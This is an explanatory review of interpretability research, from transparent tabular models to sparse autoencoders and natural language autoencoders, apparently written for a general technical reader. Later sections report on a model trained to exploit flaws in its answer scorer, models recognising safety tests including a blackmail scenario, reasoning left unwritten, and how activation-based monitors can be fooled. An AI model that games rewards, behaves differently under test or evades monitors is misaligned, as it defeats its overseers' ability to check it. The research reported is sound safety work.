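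A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this problem. Test patients normally come from the same records as the training patients, so treating asthma as protective slightly improves a model's score. An opaque model could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing. A model that scores higher on the test can therefore be more dangerous in use, and readability helps people detect this.

Removing the term stopped the model from treating asthma as protective. But the records couldn't show how patients with asthma would fare without the extra treatment, so a doctor would have to supply that knowledge.

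### Rudin's case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that people should not use opaque models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment when a transparent one would do, even if a separate program explains the opaque model's outputs. Such a post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. If a model uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race, an explanation based on race might predict its outputs quite well.

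Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with only three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
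- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, for instance, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The short list also makes clerical errors less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

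COMPAS is weak evidence about the trade-off, however, because it is opaque due to secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. A better example is a 2018 credit-risk competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Transparent models were just as accurate, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

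Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from engineers who could read the models and spot mistakes in the records. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they test every method on the same fixed dataset.

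Crook and colleagues think Rudin is too pessimistic about post-hoc explanations. They argue that methods using a network's internals can be more faithful than those that only compare its inputs with its outputs, and that even an incomplete explanation can expose a fault.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr used the effect to argue against the trade-off between accuracy and transparency in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019).

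They define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within some margin $\theta$ of the best:

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\hat L$ is a model's error on the training data, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error. If $\theta$ is 0.01, a model belongs to the set when it makes at most one more mistake per 100 cases than the best model.

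Suppose 1% of 100,000 possible models are good enough to be in the set, and 526 of the 100,000 are simple enough to read. If the simple models were a random sample of all the models, each would have a 99% chance of not being good, and the chance that none of the 526 is good would be about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. At least one model would therefore almost certainly be both simple and good. If only 0.1% of all models were good, the chance that at least one simple model is good would fall to about 41%.

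Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample, so they proved a second result under more realistic conditions. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes in a model's outputs cause only small changes in its error. If both conditions hold, a large enough Rashomon set contains several simple models.

The requirement that simple models lie close to the good ones is not always met. Suppose two yes-or-no tests are unrelated, and a patient is ill exactly when the results differ. An additive model with one curve per test can get at most three of the four combinations right, no matter how many complex models get all four. Adding a term for the pair of tests solves this case, but pair terms are not enough for a similar case with three tests.

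In practice, nobody can list all the possible models and count the good ones, so Semenova and colleagues suggest trying several standard methods. If they all perform about equally well, the set of good models is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple one.

### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcome. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends depends partly on whether they find a job, which nobody knows in advance.

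A short calculation shows one effect of noise. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability $\rho$. A model with a true error of $e$ then appears to have an error of

$$e(1-\rho)+(1-e)\rho=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e$$

The difference in error between any two models is therefore multiplied by $1-2\rho$. If a complex model has an error of 2% and a simple one 10%, reversing 30% of the outcomes raises these to 30.8% and 34%. The gap falls from 8 percentage points to 3.2, so more models come within any given margin of the best.

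Noise also makes a model's error vary more from one sample to another. Complex models then do worse on new data than on their training data, and analysts who check for this gap switch to simpler models. As Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the standard way of choosing a decision tree's depth selected shallower trees.

The Rashomon effect makes it harder to learn about the world from a readable model. If a thousand models predict a disease equally well, they may rely on different genes, so reading one shows how that model works but not which genes matter. Breiman originally used the effect to criticize statisticians who drew conclusions from a single well-fitting model. Rudin agrees that a readable model need not reveal causes, and recommends separate methods for finding them.

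### Tests on tables of data

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) describe *TabArena*, the leading benchmark for data in tables. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51, rejecting many because they were duplicates, flawed, or unrepresentative of real prediction tasks. They tested 16 types of model, including linear models, an additive model, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

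They also tested tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a vast number of other tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table with known outcomes for some rows, such a network predicts the outcomes for the rest without further training. These models did best on small datasets in 2025 and have since taken the lead overall, with linear models far behind.

TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten comparisons for every one lost. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for the foundation model of that name, which means it beats the random forest about 99% of the time. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, show that progress has been especially fast in predicting quantities rather than categories. Their model has a rating of 2,024 for predicting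 quantities, 336 points above the model they built it from.

Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that was better by 0.0001 on every dataset would have an enormous lead, although no hospital would notice the difference. To estimate how much accuracy we lose by choosing a transparent model, we need to know how large the gaps are.

Several studies from 2026 compare the accuracy of transparent and less transparent models, mostly using a type of additive model called the explainable boosting machine. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. On the 24 real datasets, the best boosted trees had an average AUC of 0.9094, and the additive model had about 0.908. On the 16 artificial datasets, the additive model came first, with 0.935 against 0.930.

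*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) finds a similarly small gap for heart disease. The additive model scored 0.8430, the best boosted trees 0.8439 and the best foundation model 0.8440. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while that foundation model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The paper attributes differences in published accuracy to leakage, where some input variables partly reveal the answer.

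This study also contains a clear case of the Rashomon effect, because models that were equally accurate overall gave some people noticeably different risks. The additive model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the boosted trees' predictions, but only 0.83 with the foundation models'.

The gap is sometimes larger. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the opaque model correctly ranked 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. A predictor rebuilt from post-hoc explanations of the opaque model was almost as accurate as the model. The paper concludes that an opaque model with explanations can be a good choice. But reading the output of one popular explanation program in the obvious way reversed every explanation. The researchers caught this mistake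 during development and added an automatic test that runs the program on a model whose behaviour they already know.

These comparisons mostly involve predicting categories, such as ill or healthy. They don't show that additive models come as close when predicting quantities, where foundation models have recently improved a lot.

### Images and language

A small example shows why additive models can't handle images. Suppose a model decides whether a black-and-white picture contains the letter A by adding up one contribution from each pixel. It should recognise both a black A on a white page and a white A on a black page. At every pixel, one of these pictures is black and the other is white, so their scores add up to the same total as those of an all-black page and an all-white page. If both letters score above the threshold for an A, at least one of the blank pages must too.

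A neural network avoids this problem because it combines pixels into edges and shapes before it classifies the image. People tried for decades to define these combinations by hand or with simple general-purpose methods. Crook and colleagues note that these attempts never performed adequately on complex images or natural language, and that networks overtook them by learning the combinations from data. The researchers take this as evidence that some patterns are too complex for simple models to capture.

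Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in these areas and attributes this to the absence of noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. This explanation fits image recognition well but language less well. Predicting the next word is very noisy because many different words can follow the same half-finished sentence, yet simple models still do poorly at it. Noise helps simple models only if some simple model is close to the good ones, and for language there seems to be none.

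Partly transparent networks exist for images. Rudin describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network its designers started from. A person can read the final sum, but a deep network still calculates the similarities, and that part remains opaque.

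Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't necessarily make them transparent, because the written steps can leave out much of what produced the answer. Studies from late 2026 found that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing the reasoning down.

### What each kind of transparency costs

On tables with named variables, making a model decomposable usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, at least for predicting categories. Making it simulatable tends to reduce accuracy more. In the comparison of six methods, two models designed to be compact had AUCs 0.006 to 0.014 lower on average than the additive model and the boosted trees. But a simulatable model can be just as accurate, as seems to be the case for predicting arrests, where the outcome is so noisy that three rules are enough.

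Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared transparent methods with one another on 216 datasets. The best methods for predicting quantities were additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a single formula that fits the data. They class such formulas as simulatable, so a model that people can run by hand is sometimes among the best transparent ones. No method was consistently best for predicting categories, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which method would work best. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

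Even decomposability is of limited use when there are thousands of variables. An additive model of the mouse brain data would need a curve for each of 45,768 genes, more than anyone would read. A program could select ten genes, but because many genes rise and fall together, another ten might predict equally well. The biologist would then have a readable model but no good reason to think its ten genes are the important ones.

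For images and language, accuracy trades off against both simulatability and decomposability. A linear model of pixels would have algorithmic transparency but would be far too inaccurate to use. Anyone who wants to learn from the best models in these areas has to study the neural networks themselves.

An organisation working with tabular data can train both a transparent model and an opaque one and measure the difference in accuracy. Rudin proposes that the law should require this comparison of anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions. A hospital could then see whether choosing the transparent model would lower AUC by 0.001 or 0.017, and decide whether to accept that loss in order to be able to find the next asthma pattern.

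## Turning a neural network's internal activity into images, features and words

To learn from the best models of images and language, people have to study the models' activations, the numbers in each layer of a neural network as it processes an input. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 of these numbers per layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations are harder to translate into a form people can perceive than a table of genes or patients, because the individual numbers have no names and nobody has a list of what there is to find.

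Researchers have tried translating activations into images, lists of features, geometric shapes and sentences. Each has led to some real findings, but several standard tests give good scores even to translations that are mostly wrong.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to some recognisable property of the input, such as being in French. If every feature needed a dimension of its own, Gemma-2-2B could represent only 2,304 of them in a layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles to one another. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector $x$ as

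$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $m$ is the number of features, which is much larger than the number of coordinates. For any one input, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

This can work because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. Suppose 20 features are present, each with a strength of 1 and a random direction. We can check for one of them by taking the inner product of $x$ with its direction. That feature contributes 1, and the other 19 contribute small amounts that add up to 0, give or take $\sqrt{19/2304}\approx0.09$. The result is close to 1 if the feature is present and close to 0 if absent. Even with 73,728 possible features, a cut-off of 0.5 would almost never give a wrong answer. However, superposition only works if few features are present at a time. If 2,000 were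 present at once, the interference would be about 0.93, nearly as large as the signal.

Reading the coordinates one by one fails because every feature affects every coordinate. In this example, a single feature typically changes a coordinate by about 0.02, while the 20 features together change it by about 0.09. Flat maps fail because they show each activation as a single dot, which can't be close to every group the activation belongs to. A French poem about a rabbit belongs with other French texts, other poems and other texts about rabbits, and an activation with 20 features may belong to 20 groups.

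Even a perfect list of features wouldn't make a network fully readable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that the connections between features also overlap. Two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that appears to do something but is only a side effect of that overlap.

### Three tests of faithfulness

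Since nobody knows a real network's true features, researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They can change the activation in a way the description suggests and check whether the output changes to match. They can use the description to predict how the network will respond to new inputs. They can also calculate the same scores for a translation with some of its parts fixed at random, to find out how much of a good score requires no learning.

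Interventions matter because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Someone might find a direction that distinguishes morning emails from evening ones, but that doesn't mean the network uses the time of day when it writes a reply.

### Images that maximise a response

Activation maximisation turns a class that a network has learned, such as "ship", into a picture. Holzinger and colleagues describe a program that starts with an image $x$ and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the probability $p(c\mid x)$ that the network assigns to class $c$. A penalty on large pixel values keeps the image from becoming extreme. The resulting pictures are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in important places.

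To get more natural pictures, researchers replace the penalty with a second model, $p(x)$, which estimates how likely an image is to occur at all. The program then looks for the image with the highest value of

$$\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

By Bayes' theorem, this is the most likely image for that class, if both models are accurate.

However, the second term can hide the network's faults. Once the network gives the class a probability of at least 90%, the first term is between −0.105 and 0, so the choice between such images depends almost entirely on $p(x)$.

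Suppose a network trained to recognise ships actually responds to open water. It gives a probability of 0.99 to a picture of empty sea and 0.95 to a picture of a ship at sea, so the first term favours the empty sea by only 0.04. A $p(x)$ fitted too closely to photographs of ships might assign the picture with the ship a probability a thousand times higher, which favours that picture by 6.9. The program would then produce a realistic ship, and the user would wrongly conclude that the network had learned what ships look like.

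Holzinger and colleagues therefore recommend a fairly crude $p(x)$ for finding faults, such as one that only favours natural colours. They recommend a more accurate one for learning about a class that the network recognises correctly, because a crude model can produce images unlike any real example. Users often don't know which case applies, but they can find out by changing the input. For example, if erasing the ship from ordinary photographs hardly lowers the probability of "ship", the network was responding to something else.

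### Sparse autoencoders

A picture of one class reveals little about the thousands of other features a network may contain. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find all of a layer's features at once. An SAE is a small network that converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from that list. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used lists of 73,728 entries. Training minimises

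$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few entries. Each entry has its own direction in the activation space, and these directions are the candidate features.

The second term makes the SAE leave out some information by design. If a single feature is present with strength $a$ and the SAE records it as $z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the SAE records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and drops any feature weaker than 0.1. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by fixing the number of non-zero entries instead of penalizing their size.

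Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces unlabeled directions in a network's internal activity. To label one, a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The label therefore describes the strongest cases and may be wrong about the weaker ones. Early SAEs trained on small language models produced directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

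In biology, researchers can sometimes check a feature's label against existing knowledge. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features from models trained on DNA and ranks them by how accurately they pick out known elements of genomes. This is much more reliable than guessing a label from a few examples, but it works only for concepts biologists already have.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 coordinates and contained about 20 of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

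An SAE can score well on reconstruction despite such poor recovery because common features contribute most of the variance, so missing most of the rare ones barely lowers the score. In this dataset, the most common feature could occur up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest, and the most common 9% accounted for nearly 60% of all occurrences. Missing rare features is a serious problem for anyone hoping to discover something new, because a rare disease or an unusual kind of reasoning would also be rare in the activations.

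Rarity wasn't the only cause. Even when all the features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered just three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. Another type recovered 99.9% of them.

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
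|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored by a program | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines were only partly random, because the rest of each SAE could still learn. In one version, every direction could also turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The experiment therefore shows that the usual scores, including one based on intervention, can't establish that trained SAEs have found the network's own features, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

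### Reading single neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons, the simple units in a network's layers, seemed unreadable. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread this evidence, and that the model's late layers were messy mainly because of faults in its design. After ordinary design improvements that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

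In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. Many neurons that appear to mix topics started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

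A companion study by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting networks, tested descriptions of neurons more directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. A second model could then use a neuron's description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's subject. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, most of the random passages have nothing to do with Colorado.

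The researchers also ran two harder tests. In the first, they replaced a neuron's strong activity with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. In the second, they used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This second test is activation maximisation with words instead of pixels, and its result is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives a neuron's strongest responses.

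A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts when people examine the inputs that activate it, but make sense when they examine its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, who is also called John. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but its automatic label, based on the inputs that activated it, didn't mention the name. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

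A network can be hard to follow even when its individual neurons are readable. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of the neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But that leaves 320 neurons per layer for every token, and people can consider only about four variables together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to follow as a whole, even if each part is easier to describe.

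### The tree of life in a DNA model

Some properties can't be fully described by a list of separate features. The days of the week form a cycle, and researchers have found that language models represent them in a circle. A list could give each day its own entry but wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* describes a far more complicated shape. Evo 2 is a neural network that the Arc Institute trained to predict DNA sequences. The researchers gave it randomly chosen stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria, covering about 5% of each genome, and averaged its activations for each species. They chose the stretches separately for each species so that two species wouldn't have similar activations just because the same gene was sampled from both.

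They then linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species as the shortest route along the links. These distances rose with evolutionary distance, which biologists estimate from mutations in 120 genes. The main exceptions were pairs that included a species from a group of bacteria without cell walls.

Next, they trained a projection to make the distances match the evolutionary tree. Ten dimensions were enough for a correlation of 0.98 and accounted for about 70% of the variance. When they left whole branches of the tree out of the training, the correlation for those branches was still about 0.9. The 0.9 correlation is more informative because the projection wasn't fitted to those species.

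**This doesn't show that Evo 2 represents ancestry itself.** Related bacteria tend to use similar combinations of DNA letters, so Evo 2 may be tracking those combinations instead. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters predicted positions in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. A good baseline would be to fit the same kind of projection to these frequencies alone. If it matched the tree equally well, Evo 2's internal activity would have added nothing to what the frequencies already show.

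Researchers could test whether the network uses this shape by moving an activation from one species' position to another's and checking whether the DNA that Evo 2 predicts shifts towards the second species. Goodfire did not report such an experiment. In separate work with SAE features from the Evo models, Goodfire described attempts to steer DNA generation as promising but at an early stage.

People can't see ten dimensions, so Goodfire illustrated the shape with UMAP maps, whose gaps and distances are unreliable. The researchers also needed the known tree to find the ten dimensions. The method can therefore confirm that a network contains knowledge people already have, but finding a structure that no biologist has described would require a different approach.

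### Describing activations in words

SAE features and geometric shapes both need an expert to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to avoid this step at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the average of

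$$\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the description and $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

This formula doesn't require $z$ to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. Reconstruction explained about 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% by the end of training.

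In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Before it wrote that line, the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

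The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. It also didn't rule out that adding a vector for "mouse" makes the word more likely anywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers told the model that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one, and it nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. Changing the activation in a random direction had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

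The most practically useful case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning the other language long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Anyone with access to the training data could check this finding without trusting the descriptions.

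They also asked AI agents to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

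The text the model was reading contradicts or fails to support most of the claims in these descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found this for between 76% and 93% of claims when they checked NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. In one case, a sentence gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different names, all wrong.

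These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because a correct claim that the model is about to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word hadn't appeared yet. But this doesn't explain claims that the text contradicts, which are also common. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test on another model in which nearly every description contained at least one claim that conflicted with the surrounding context.

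The same descriptions also contained a lot of accurate information. In Lek and colleagues' tests, a language model that saw only the description answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79–86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* explains how descriptions can be this informative and still contain errors. To choose between two accounts of what a model is doing, a reader needs only the claims on which the accounts differ to be right.

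Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction is the wrong test of whether a description is true. Accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description can still be false. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description that named a particular Korean historical chronicle when the text only concerned Korean historical records. The wrong title still helps the reconstructor identify the right subject. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. Training can therefore reward false claims that help reconstruction.

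It can also fail to reward a useful truth. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down and all have length one. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But right and left average to zero, just as all four do, so the reconstructor still has no better guess. If $\mu$ is the average of the remaining possibilities, the lowest possible expected error for a reconstruction of length one is

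$$2-2\|\mu\|$$

This is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no credit for being right.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the false claims more frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues found in three open models that it rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues also developed a training method that rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations, even when their average stays the same. The method kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but did not eliminate them.

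Another danger is that the two models could develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the reconstructor that trained alongside the verbaliser with scores from an independent one, which would not have learned such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But this test can't detect false statements, because rewording or translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true.

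**Errors are harder to notice in sentences than in images or features.** A distorted image may look odd, and people can see when an SAE feature has no clear meaning, but an invented name or motive reads just like a correct one. People can check claims about the input by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning or whether it has recognised a test this way, and those are usually the claims they care about most.

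Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. Both rules worked for claims about the input, but nobody has shown that they work equally well for claims about a model's internal state. Repetition is weaker evidence than several independent reports, because the same verbaliser produces every description and may repeat a mistake.

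Another problem with asking direct questions about an activation is that the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer such questions, rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. When one model was asked about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

Other methods limit how much the describing model can fabricate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text. A person can inspect the intermediate text, and the method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best alternative. However, it tests what information remains in an activation, not how the network uses it.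 The Jacobian lens uses a fixed linear calculation for each layer to list words that the activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey recently improved it in *Circuits Updates* (2026). The lens can't generate a false explanation connecting the words, so it is a useful cross-check on an NLA, though its list is much less informative.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was finding it feasible to translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on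 its models, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved away from complete explanations a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

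The computation they require also limits these monitors. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe the activation at a single token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. So when they tested whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests, they sampled 50 tokens from each response. On most of the tests, the descriptions contained signs of this recognition that the model's own text lacked. But in a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, it sometimes wrote openly that it might be in a test, and reading the sampled descriptions detected this less often than reading the model's own text.

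## Whether people perform better with the translated result

A translation can be faithful without helping anyone perform better. In most experiments that compare people's work with and without a machine's help, people do better with the help, but not as well as the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. The most direct evidence that people can learn something new from a model's activations comes from four chess players.

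### The test of augmentation

Let $P_H$ be the average score of people working alone, $P_M$ the score of the machine alone, and $P_{HM}$ the score of people working with the machine. The machine augments people if

$$P_{HM}>P_H$$

The two are fully complementary if together they also beat the machine:

$$P_{HM}>\max(P_H,P_M)$$

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the second result synergy. They illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same set of experiments:

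| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with the machine's help than without it on both tasks. On the bird task, people and the machine together also did better than the machine alone, but on the hotel reviews the machine would have done better without people.

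If people's mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People who always knew which answer to trust could reach those figures. The people in the study came close on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the machine is wrong.

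Augmentation alone can be enough where the law or safety requires a person to make the decision. But people can improve without understanding anything, by copying the answers of a better machine. To help rule this out, researchers can give one group the machine's bare answer and another the translated result, and see whether the translation adds anything. They can also take the machine away and test whether people have kept what they learned.

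### Chess ideas taught to four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach people those ideas.

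AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's own games on which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that separates the preferred line from the others:

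$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-}\ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

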